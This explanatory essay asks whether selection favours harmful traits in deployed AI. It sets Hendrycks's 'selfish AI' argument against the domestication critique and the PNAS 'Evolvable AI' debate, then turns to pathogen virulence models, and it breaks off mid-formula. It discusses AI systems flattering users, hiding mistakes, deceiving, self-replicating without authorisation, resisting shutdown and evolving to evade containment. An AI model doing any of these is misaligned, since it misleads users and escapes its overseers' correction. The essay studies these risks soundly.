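# Which traits selection favours in widely deployed AI systems, and whether they evolve like pathogens

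## What selection on AI systems means

Selection is the process by which some variants become more common because they leave more copies than others. Biologists use the idea to explain how organisms change over generations, and other fields have applied it to languages, markets and technologies. Its application to machines is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, traces it to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 imagined machines gaining supremacy over the world. Today, people adopt some AI systems and abandon others, companies imitate the ones that sell, and developers build new models out of old ones. If the popular systems differ consistently from the abandoned ones, the AI systems in use will become more like the popular ones, whether or not anyone wanted that.

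A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes variants with a trait leave more copies than variants without it. Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants a variant leaves, so calling a variant fit doesn't mean it is good. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists both being useful to the user and only appearing useful as traits that could raise an AI system's fitness.

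### Lewontin's conditions

The usual test for whether selection can occur comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity), and different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation). Lewontin's later wording, quoted in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, describes heredity more simply as offspring resembling their parents. Biologists generally accept the three conditions as a summary, according to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026), and argue mostly about how genetic drift, meaning change by chance, fits in.

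The conditions for selection don't require genes, because cultural transmission can also meet the heredity condition. They don't require scarcity either. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and selection occurs simply because one strain divides faster. An AI model can likewise lose market share without losing any users, if a rival gains users more quickly.

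Variation among AI systems is easy to find. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) catalogued 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. Many descend from one another in a nearly literal sense through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) gives a formula in which a procedure takes the parent's parameters and a new dataset and produces the child's parameters. Hendrycks adds that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, since developers reuse architectures and datasets that worked.

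It is less settled how closely descendants resemble their parents. Laufer and colleagues compared models' metadata, which are labels such as task, language and licence. Models in one family had more similar labels than models drawn at random, though the licence changed in 15% of parent-child pairs and the task in 23%. But two siblings, fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. It seems that people who fine-tune models tend to change them in the same directions. Metadata also don't show whether a model flatters or misleads. *PhyloLM* (2024) gets closer to behaviour by using models' outputs. For five Mistral models, its method recovered a family tree very close to the true one, apart from the root. Outputs therefore contain traces of ancestry, but this does not establish that any particular trait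 is inherited.

Models are copied unevenly. The IBM model Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives when Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, but only two of its eighteen direct children had derivatives of their own. This unevenness doesn't show whether the successful models succeeded because of their traits. Boudry and Friederich stress that systems can meet Lewontin's conditions to varying degrees, depending partly on how much success comes from an individual's own characteristics rather than accident. They also point out that AI developers borrow from competitors' models as well as from their own earlier ones. This borrowing mixes lines of descent and somewhat weakens selection.

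### What gets copied, and who chooses

Philosophers of biology distinguish the replicator, which is copied, from the interactor, which interacts with its environment as a whole and whose success or failure causes some replicators to be copied more than others (*Units and Levels of Selection*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This distinction matters more for AI than for most organisms because a single conversation involves several things that people can copy separately.

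There are the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There is usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. And there is a persona, the character the model presents in conversation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how personas arise: in learning to predict text, a model learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whom users then meet. (The "selection" in their title happens inside one model. It is not selection in Lewontin's sense.)

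| What gets copied | How | Who selects |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Developers run more instances; anyone can download an open model | Users who adopt or leave; developers who keep or retire a model |
| Fine-tuned descendants | Someone trains an existing model further and publishes the result | People who modify open models; platforms that rank and host them |
| System prompts | Operators reuse and edit instructions that worked | Businesses that run AI agents, and their customers |
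| Personas, by way of text that evokes them | Users post the text or paste it into another model | Users, forum moderators, developers |
| Text that re-enters training data | Developers collect online text, some of it AI-written, for the next model | Whoever publishes the text and whoever filters the data |

The essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator, the thing that spreads, is an underlying pattern of text, and that the persona is a symptom of it. If that is right, a persona's sincerity or kindness is little evidence of how the pattern affects the people who pass it on.

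The population size of an AI lineage depends on whether one counts conversations, which gives a huge number, or sets of weights, which may give only one. The instances share weights and infrastructure, as *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes, so one failure can affect all of them together. Staying in use matters as well as multiplying. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that reproductive output is only one proxy for fitness and that survival also contributes to the future population.

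### Training, design and chance

AI systems change for reasons other than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes three mechanisms in a mathematical model. In Darwinian adaptation, each lineage's behaviour stays fixed and the population changes only because some lineages grow faster than others. In Lamarckian adaptation, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. In agent-directed adaptation, individuals also generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. Ordinary training is closer to Lamarckian adaptation because it changes a model itself rather than the proportions of different models in a population.

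Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, could come from training or from users' choices between models. Hendrycks traces it to training, in which human raters reward a model for saying what they already believe. It could also spread because users switch from blunt models to flattering ones, even if no model changes. We can't tell which happened just by observing that chatbots have become more flattering, and the two causes need different remedies.

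Selection can act on systems that people design deliberately. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting, so dog breeding satisfies them. Design does change which traits are favoured, which is why Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. Markets fall between the two, because every purchase is a deliberate choice but, as Boudry and Friederich concede, those choices together can produce an outcome that nobody intended.

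Chance is hard to rule out as the cause of a change in a population of AI systems. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of twenty AI agents that differed only in their system prompts. In a neutral version of the experiment, they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen prompts, so an agent's performance had no effect on its survival. After 25 rounds, an average of fewer than seven of the twenty founding lineages remained. Average accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but the rewriting step may have tended to make prompts more elaborate. Without the neutral version, a reader could easily have mistaken the rise for selection in favour of accuracy.

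Where selection does operate, it can change traits that nobody selected for, because traits that share a cause change together. Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for every token (the word fragments in which language models write) in a market where nothing rewarded errors. The surviving prompts produced shorter but worse answers, since a model that writes out fewer steps makes more mistakes.

### A variant that starts at one per cent

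Suppose a new variant makes up 1% of all copies, and in each round people copy it 10% more often than its rival. The easiest way to follow it is through the odds, the ratio of the variant's copies to the rival's. They start at 1 to 99. If each copy of the rival leaves *w* copies in a round, each copy of the variant leaves 1.1*w*, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1.1 whatever *w* is. After *t* rounds:

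odds = (1/99) × 1.1^*t*

The variant reaches half the population when the odds reach 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 rounds. Its share grows slowly at first, to about 2.5% after 10 rounds and 9% after 24. After reaching half, it takes another 48 rounds to reach about 99%. A variant that starts out rarer takes longer, and one that began as one copy in ten thousand would need about 97 rounds to reach half. A stronger advantage speeds up the change. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which pollen of one type has a 2.7 to 1 advantage over another, enough to cut the weaker type's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. At a 10% advantage, the same cut takes about 24 generations.

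The example's main assumption is that descendants resemble their parents. If one copy in eleven loses the trait, only 1.0 of every 1.1 copies still carry it, and the advantage is gone. The licence and task labels on Hugging Face change more often than that. If behavioural traits were equally unstable, a 10% edge in copying would not be enough to spread them. A trait can also spread with no copying advantage if most people who fine-tune a model push it towards that trait.

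The example also assumes that the advantage stays constant, that the population is large enough for luck not to matter, and that the contest lasts all 48 rounds. If a round is a month, that is four years, whereas *Persona Parasitology* describes developers updating or replacing models within months. The variant's share follows an S-shaped curve over time, and Laufer and colleagues found S-shaped growth in the ten largest model families on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of selection, because they measured each family's size, not its share against a rival, and many things that spread through a network grow this way.

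### Why pathogens

A virus needs a host to reproduce and may harm it in the process. AI systems likewise depend on people and their machines for copying, and some of what makes people copy a system may be bad for them. *Persona Parasitology* builds its case on this similarity, arguing that a pattern of text can redirect people's attention and time and has routes to new hosts. It likens such patterns to viruses more than to bacteria because they cannot act on their own. Hendrycks draws a similar comparison with ideas on social media that spread even when they hurt the people who hold them. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a narrower point about diseases that jump from animals to humans. They argue that experts knew the possible routes before COVID-19 and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

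Biologists also have a developed theory of virulence, the harm an infection does to its host. The trade-off hypothesis holds that a pathogen cannot spread faster without becoming more virulent, so the strain with the highest R0 (the average number of new infections from one infected host in a fully susceptible population) often has intermediate virulence.

Whether any of this carries over to AI systems is an empirical question, and *Persona Parasitology* itself lists several reasons for doubt: patterns of text recombine freely, language models can do something like reasoning about what works, and people control the training and the platforms. Another difference is that harm may not automatically slow an AI system's spread. A pathogen that kills its host early loses that host's help in spreading, but an AI system may harm someone other than the user who keeps it in circulation.

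Do the traits that get an AI system copied more also make it more harmful? Where they do, does the harm then limit its spread, because users leave, developers withdraw the model or platforms block it? To answer these questions, researchers would need to measure copying and harm in the same set of variants for long enough to see whether the harmful ones become less common.

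## The argument that selection makes AI selfish, and its critics

The best-known argument about which traits selection favours in AI comes from Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He argues that competition between companies and between militaries will select AI systems much as nature selects organisms. His first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise decide which systems survive. His second is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if nobody set out to build them that way.

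Hendrycks uses "selfish" as biologists do, to mean egoistic or nepotistic behaviour that helps an individual's own information propagate, often at the expense of others. Altruistic behaviour helps others' information propagate. Neither requires a motive. A male lion often kills cubs that a rival fathered, which makes their mother ready to mate again, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon die out among lions. Hendrycks writes that, by the same standard, an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless has often behaved selfishly.

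*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies "selfish" to any trait that expands AI's influence at the expense of humans. Its examples include AI systems that help people develop successors that are more intelligent but harder to interpret. Such a system might have no goals, and the people it helps might be delighted with the result. So someone could accept that selection favours selfish AI in this sense without accepting that it favours AI that lies to its operators or resists being switched off. An argument that selection favours those traits has to rest on the details of how AI systems compete.

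### How competition does the selecting

Hendrycks illustrates the argument with a story about the near future, in which companies give AI agents open-ended goals and constraints of varying strictness. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. The less constrained agent may rarely break the law, but it does better when doing so helps, and rival companies copy the more successful design.

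Oversight erodes in a similar way. Managers check an agent's work carefully at first, but after a year without errors, the checking looks like a waste of money. A firm that keeps paying for it falls behind firms that stopped. Also, if some systems are easy to turn off and others are built into a company's daily operations, more of the second kind will remain after enough rounds of replacement, whether or not either kind tends to protect itself.

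A careful developer can't avoid this selection pressure alone, because altruistic AI from one laboratory has to compete with less altruistic AI from another. Hendrycks allows that global and economic coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this competition.

His historical evidence is mostly about transparency. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, was more capable and much harder to understand. Large language models continued both trends and acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. Developers repeatedly gave up transparency for performance. But an opaque system isn't necessarily selfish, and in none of these examples did a system that was more selfish, in the ordinary sense of the word, displace a less selfish one.

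Evolution also produces cooperation, so the argument needs a reason why AI wouldn't cooperate with people. Biologists explain much altruism by kinship (an animal that helps its relatives helps copies of its own genes) or by reciprocity. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass humans in every aspect of cognition. Such systems might gain little from human help. Today's systems depend on people for electricity, hardware and nearly all of their copying, so the case for selfishness is stronger for hypothetical future systems than for current ones.

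Hendrycks supports the claim that Darwinian logic applies to AI with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an individual and its copies, and a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes between parent and copy, which for AI would include deliberate redesign. Because the formula holds for any population, it doesn't establish whether the first term is positive for selfishness.

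Suppose that two in ten AI systems hide their mistakes from users, and that copies behave like their originals. If each of these two systems leaves three copies and each of the others leaves two, the share that hides mistakes rises from 20% to 27% in one round. If testers find and discard half of the copies that hide mistakes, the share falls to 16% instead. The trait and its appeal to users are the same in both cases, but in the second, testers also select which copies remain. Hendrycks's critics start from this difference.

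### Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But they argue that this doesn't make selfishness likely, because populations that meet the conditions can still differ greatly in how closely they resemble a textbook case of evolution.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith to describe those differences. It gives every evolving population a position in an imaginary "Darwinian space", where each dimension measures one respect in which populations can be more or less Darwinian. One dimension is how faithfully individuals copy themselves. Another is whether specialised cells handle reproduction, as they do in animals. A third is how smooth the fitness landscape is, which means roughly whether a small change in design brings a small change in success. "Paradigmatic" populations score highly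 on many dimensions. Marginal ones include slime moulds, which have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest of the body, and empires, which grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves well but don't vary.

Boudry and Friederich find AI development far from the paradigmatic corner on several dimensions:

| Dimension | Paradigmatic evolution | AI development |
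|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Rare copying errors and recombination | Unclear; perhaps errors, perhaps deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes wholesale replacement |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from competitors and older systems |
| Direction | None; selection is blind | Engineers, customers and regulators choose with some foresight |

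They consider direction the most important. Intelligent agents can direct evolution by choosing which variants to produce and which to keep. Choosing which to keep matters more, because even when variants are random, consistent selection will move evolution towards whatever the selectors want.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting the meaning of "natural selection". He shows that AI development involves natural selection in Lewontin's minimal sense, which also covers dog breeding. He then predicts selfishness from the record of blind selection, using examples such as lions, cuckoos and parasitic flukes. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the distinction between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but it greatly affects which traits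 selection favours, which is the subject of Hendrycks's conclusion.

The objection refutes the general inference from selection to selfishness, but it doesn't rule out the more specific mechanisms in Hendrycks's story, such as a company preferring an agent with weaker constraints. In that case the company has foresight and chooses the agent knowing that its constraints are weaker.

### AI as a domesticated species

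Boudry and Friederich propose domestication as the better comparison. A species usually counts as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient as a result. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. An animal population that escapes human control and breeds on its own has gone feral.

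By this criterion AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decide which systems to develop, approve and release, and they generally try to weed out those that appear deceitful or hungry for power. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs and got them, and a military could deliberately select the most lethal AI. They argue that the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeders want, whereas under blind selection a drive for self-preservation helps in virtually all circumstances.

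An AI that understood the breeders' criteria might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system needs selfish aims before it has any reason to hide them, so the scenario presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. A properly Darwinian version would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

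This answer works against scheming as an explanation of where selfishness comes from, but less well against concealment in general, which can arise without any intention to conceal. If testers discard every model whose faults they can detect, the released models will have only faults that testers can't detect. Repeating the process makes the remaining faults harder to find. Those faults need not be selfish, but even conscientious breeding can favour traits the breeders never wanted.

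Competition between companies poses a different problem for the comparison, because a market can produce results that none of its participants would choose. Boudry and Friederich reply that other dangerous technologies became safer despite competition. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying became much safer. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. They conclude that competition doesn't erode safety as long as consumer preferences, regulation and liability law all favour safety.

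Aviation is good evidence that competition can favour safety when buyers can see the danger and bear it themselves. A plane crash is public, and its victims include the airline's customers, so a dangerous airline loses business. But aviation is weak evidence about products that satisfy their buyers while harming them slowly. Someone whose chatbot flatters them may not recognise any harm, and if the harm falls on other people, the user has little reason to switch.

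Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences. AI has so many applications that regulators can't list its failure modes in advance as they can for a reactor, and its workings are opaque even to its makers. They reply that opacity was normal for most of the history of breeding. Farmers selected crops for food without knowing the molecular basis of inheritance, and new varieties of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous. This is a fair reply to the charge that opacity makes selection blind, but the potatoes show that deliberate selection can still have dangerous results.

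They also agree with Hendrycks that if advanced AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection would probably favour self-preservation and dominance, and the danger would be grave.

### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, examines whether AI is approaching that condition. Two of its authors are evolutionary biologists and the third is an AI researcher. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they expect such systems soon. Their breeder scenario, in which people control copying, corresponds to domestication, and their ecosystem scenario corresponds to a population that has gone feral.

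Confined software ecosystems of this kind already exist. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long response to the paper, Boudry recounts the paper's example of Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations, Tierra produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races between them, though no one had specified any of these as a goal.

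The two sides disagree about how close current AI research comes to this. Müller and his co-authors point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, uses a language model to write a modified version and tests the result. The process improves the agents' ability to write code, including the code of later agents. Boudry objects that people designed the coding benchmarks used as tests, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it has offspring. None of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that people control the process, and the system is a breeder scenario with unusually fast breeding. But the people who choose a benchmark decide only how agents are scored, and an agent can raise its score in ways they didn't foresee.

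Müller and his co-authors also argue that the domestication comparison assumes centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread, and they think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that animal and plant breeding was rarely centralised either. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops through separate and often unconscious decisions. He adds that a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type, just as breeders produced many different kinds of dog.

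The reply depends on how much selectors' preferences vary. If one user wants a concise assistant and another wants a talkative one, their choices produce diversity. But if nearly everyone stays longer with a system that praises them, even a million independent choices will favour systems that praise. The family resemblances that Laufer and colleagues found on Hugging Face suggest that people who modify open models share some preferences.

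### Is breeding for engagement blind?

The sharpest disagreement is about what happens after a developer releases a model. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors argue that selection acts at several stages of a system's life. A developer may select for docility. Platforms then select for engagement, virality or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries select for offensive capability. Later stages can so "reintroduce 'selfish' traits despite initial domestication efforts."

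Boudry grants that this may happen and could cause social harm, but he denies that it is blind natural selection. He compares a company that breeds a chatbot to hold people's attention to a tobacco company that designs cigarettes to be addictive. In both cases, he argues, the harm comes from people who want profit, and calling the product selfish adds nothing. Müller and his co-authors ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC. Boudry likens this to saying that poodle genes manipulate people through fluffy fur. One can talk that way, but the breeders' preferences already explain the fur.

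Each side is right about a different part of the process. A platform manager might try several models and keep the one with the longest conversations, perhaps without knowing that it prolongs them by agreeing with everything users say or by making it awkward to leave. The manager is deliberately breeding for long conversations, but the selection for flattery is blind because nobody chose that trait or even looked for it.

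Boudry and Friederich recount that Darwin placed "unconscious selection" between methodical breeding and natural selection. The term covered changes that people caused by favouring certain animals without planning to alter the breed. It describes selection for engagement better than either of the labels in the dispute. Once a manager discovers that flattery explains the long conversations and keeps the model anyway, the selection becomes methodical and the comparison with tobacco fits.

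The harm to the user is the same whether a company breeds an AI system for engagement or a program spreads by copying itself across other people's computers, but the remedies differ. Regulators can fine the company, and the company can change its selection criteria. Neither option is available for the self-copying program.

### Capability and control

Animal breeders mostly selected traits that didn't affect their ability to keep control of the animals, such as coat colour or the taste of milk. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be harder to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, presents this contrast as a central part of the PNAS paper's case. If the ability to escape control is correlated with the ability to do useful work, developers who select for useful work will also select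 for the ability to escape, even if they don't intend to.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control than before. He argues that a desire for dominance doesn't come automatically with intelligence, and that either a programmer or thousands of generations of blind selection would have to produce it.

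Chess programs do show that performance at one task can rise without limit without causing harm. But a chess program can't write software, persuade its operator or notice that someone is testing it, and a general-purpose agent becomes more valuable as it gets better at these or similar tasks. The argument in the PNAS paper requires only that an AI be able to escape control and have some occasion to do so. A badly specified task could provide that occasion even if the AI had no desire for dominance. According to the paper, even intelligence is unnecessary. The rabies virus has none, but it manipulates the mammals it infects.

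PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's response as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, with a reply from the original authors, Müller and colleagues, in July 2026. They add that evaluation of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators will judge systems by their behaviour without understanding the mechanism behind it, which limits their ability to test for rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also worked from behaviour alone until recently.

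The scale is different, however. A breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, or at worst a litter, while a developer who misjudges a model releases the same fault everywhere the model is used. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of revealing the fault. If people then hold a hundred million conversations with the model each day, the failure will occur about a hundred times a day.

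The letter and reply also differ over deception. Müller and colleagues think that deceptive systems, especially ones that can act on their own, could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including reproduction. Boudry replies that in biology, deception means transmitting false information to benefit one's own survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't know it is deceiving predators, but its genes spread because the patterns work. He argues that a deployed language model's false statements imitate human writing, and that its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. In his earlier response, he also argued that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, so the trait lowers fitness if it affects fitness at all.

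Boudry's definition is useful, but it may not fit the facts as well as he suggests. In Hendrycks's example of a system that only appears useful, propagation does depend on a false impression. A model that overstates the quality of its work may keep customers who can't check it, and the developer may build the next version from the one that customers kept. Retraining counteracts this only if the developer notices the overstatement. Neither side offers a measurement of which effect is larger.

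Müller and his co-authors also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that forgoing a technology has downsides too, and he cites the suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine during the pandemic. They also disagree about the paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. The principle concerns what governments should do while the question is open, and it is not evidence about which traits are spreading.

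### Containment that selects for evasion

An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones, which then multiply with fewer competitors. The PNAS paper predicts the same of attempts to contain evolving AI, because any imperfect control will select most strongly for the ability to circumvent it. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper therefore recommends that the reproduction of AI systems remain under central human control that is "absolute and complete".

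Boudry accepts the mechanism but rejects the prediction of catastrophe. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and would then be very hard to eradicate. But he expects something like the contest between malware and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a permanent winner, and he expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down the feral kind. He also argues from biology that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and later added that viruses often become less lethal.

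The comparison with antibiotics holds only if variants differ in a heritable ability to evade control and some survive each attempt at removal. If a company retires a model that runs only on its own servers, no copies survive, so there is no selection for evasion. If a platform filters out a harmful prompt that users have already copied and reworded, the wordings the filter misses stay in circulation. An open-weight model falls between these cases because nobody can recall the downloaded copies, but they don't change unless someone changes them.

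Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and copied themselves onto other machines without authorisation. They think this behaviour could lead to the ecosystem scenario, but they don't yet regard it as a product of evolution. Copying alone isn't enough for that scenario, because selection can't act on identical copies.

### Selection for pleasing people

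Eric Drexler, an engineer who reached similar conclusions independently of Boudry, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that selection in machine learning, unlike selection in biology, does not target a system's own persistence at any level. Biological selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to stay alive leaves no descendants, so every ability that animals have evolved was useful, directly or indirectly, for survival and reproduction. In machine learning, training keeps the parameters that reduce errors on a task. Researchers keep the architectures that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably give useful systems and the datasets that lead to desired behaviour.

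It is also often unclear what would persist. A single AI product may call on dozens of models, each started for a brief task and then shut down, and separate instances may share updates based on what all of them encountered. Knowledge and habits carry over from one version to the next, but there is no individual whose survival they serve. Language models sometimes produce text about wanting to survive, which Drexler attributes to training data written by people, who want to survive. He regards this behaviour as a learned pattern that depends on context and that developers can modify.

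Like Boudry and Friederich, Drexler compares AI to domestic animals, whose useful and pleasing traits tend to make them less fit for life in the wild. But the comparison doesn't reassure him, because his main worry is evolution towards pleasing humans, "with catastrophic consequences". He argues that social media algorithms have produced addiction and polarisation while doing what companies optimised them to do, which was to increase engagement. An AI could likewise become very good at giving people what they appear to want while weakening their judgement and independence.

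Drexler thus separates the question of whether AI systems will pursue their own survival from the question of whether the systems that spread will be bad for people, which Hendrycks's use of "selfish" conflates. Systems that don't pursue their own survival could still spread and be bad for people. Boudry and Friederich make a related point about genes, which can spread "selfishly" by producing altruistic individuals.

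Drexler's account is stronger for training than for what happens afterwards. Even if no training objective rewards persistence, customers and companies still keep some products and drop others, and a product that is hard to leave will tend to stay in use. That selection is enough to produce Hendrycks's example of a system that nobody can easily switch off. Drexler concedes something close to this in a footnote, where he lists economic pressures among the ways self-preserving behaviour could still arise. He calls such risks contingent, meaning that they depend on particular conditions, so people can address them.

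### What argument cannot settle

Shortly after Hendrycks's paper appeared, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticised it for relying on a string of verbal arguments when biologists and economists have plenty of formal models of the subject. The same criticism applies to much of what the critics wrote. Lions, spaniels, airlines and chess programs are all real cases of selection, but they support different conclusions because selection favoured different traits in each. Choosing the best analogy requires knowing which traits selection favours in AI, which is the question the analogies were meant to answer.

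Building a model would at least require each side to state its assumptions, such as how quickly developers notice a harmful trait compared with how quickly it spreads, but it would not supply the values of these quantities. In the earlier example of ten systems, concealment spreads if testers discard fewer than a third of the concealers' copies and declines if they discard more. Hendrycks in effect expects testers to discard fewer than a third because competition makes testing expensive, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect them to discard more because customers and regulators punish concealment.

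The line between breeder and ecosystem has the same problem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, find the distinction useful but hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing five properties of any deployment:

- whether it can create new instances of itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
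- whether anything rewrites or merges them
- what selection pressures act on the variants, such as benchmarks, engagement or evasion
- what access the system has to browsers, cloud resources, robots and the like

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering everything from system prompts to merged models. Such an assessment could establish that a deployment can evolve and identify some of the pressures on it. Someone would still have to use the lineage records to count which variants left more copies to learn whether a trait such as flattery or concealment is becoming more or less common.

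## How theory says pathogens balance harm and spread

Biologists count a pathogen's copies by counting infections. Their usual measure of fitness is R0, the number of new infections per infected host in a fully susceptible population. Levin (1996), in *The Evolution and Maintenance of Virulence in Microparasites*, works from the standard formula for a disease that passes directly from host to host:

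R0 = βN/(μ + α + ν)

- β is the transmission rate, at which an infected host infects each susceptible host
- N is the number of susceptible hosts (strictly, their density)
- μ is the background death rate, at which hosts die of other causes
- α is the virulence, the extra death rate that the infection causes
- ν is the recovery rate

The top of the fraction, βN, is the number of new infections per day. The bottom adds up the rates of the three ways an infection can end, and one divided by that sum is the average length of an infection. So R0 is the number of new infections per day multiplied by the average length of an infection in days. If the three rates add up to 0.2 per day, an infection lasts five days on average, and a pathogen that reaches one new host a day has an R0 of 5.

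Because α is a rate, it differs from the share of infected hosts that die. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects but takes years to do so, which is why Levin calls it "not a very virulent virus" by this measure. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues warn in *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (2015) that the rate and the share can move in opposite directions as a pathogen evolves. The formula has no separate term for suffering, so illness affects the result only if it changes how long hosts live, how fast they recover or how many others they infect.

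### The avirulence hypothesis

For much of the twentieth century, biologists expected pathogens to evolve towards harmlessness. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* (Kun, Hubai and colleagues, 2023) traces this avirulence hypothesis to Theobald Smith. A pathogen gains nothing by killing its host, because a dead host can't pass it on. On this view, a severe disease was a sign that the pathogen was new to its host species. Levin complains that nobody could refute the idea, because if an old disease such as malaria remained deadly, the idea's defenders could always reply that the disease wasn't old enough.

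He also objects to arguing from the good of the pathogen as a whole. Gentle treatment of hosts may help every strain in a population, but a gentle strain spreads only if it leaves more copies than its harsher rivals. The formula for R0 gives the hypothesis a sounder basis. Suppose that β, α and ν can each change without affecting the others. A mutation that lowers α then lengthens the infection without changing β or ν, and the strain that carries it infects more hosts. By the same reasoning, selection favours a higher β and a lower ν. The pathogen would eventually become highly contagious, incurable and harmless.

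### Linking harm to spread

A pathogen spreads by multiplying inside its host, and multiplying is also what does the damage. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May therefore let transmission and recovery depend on virulence:

R0 = β(α)N/(μ + α + ν(α))

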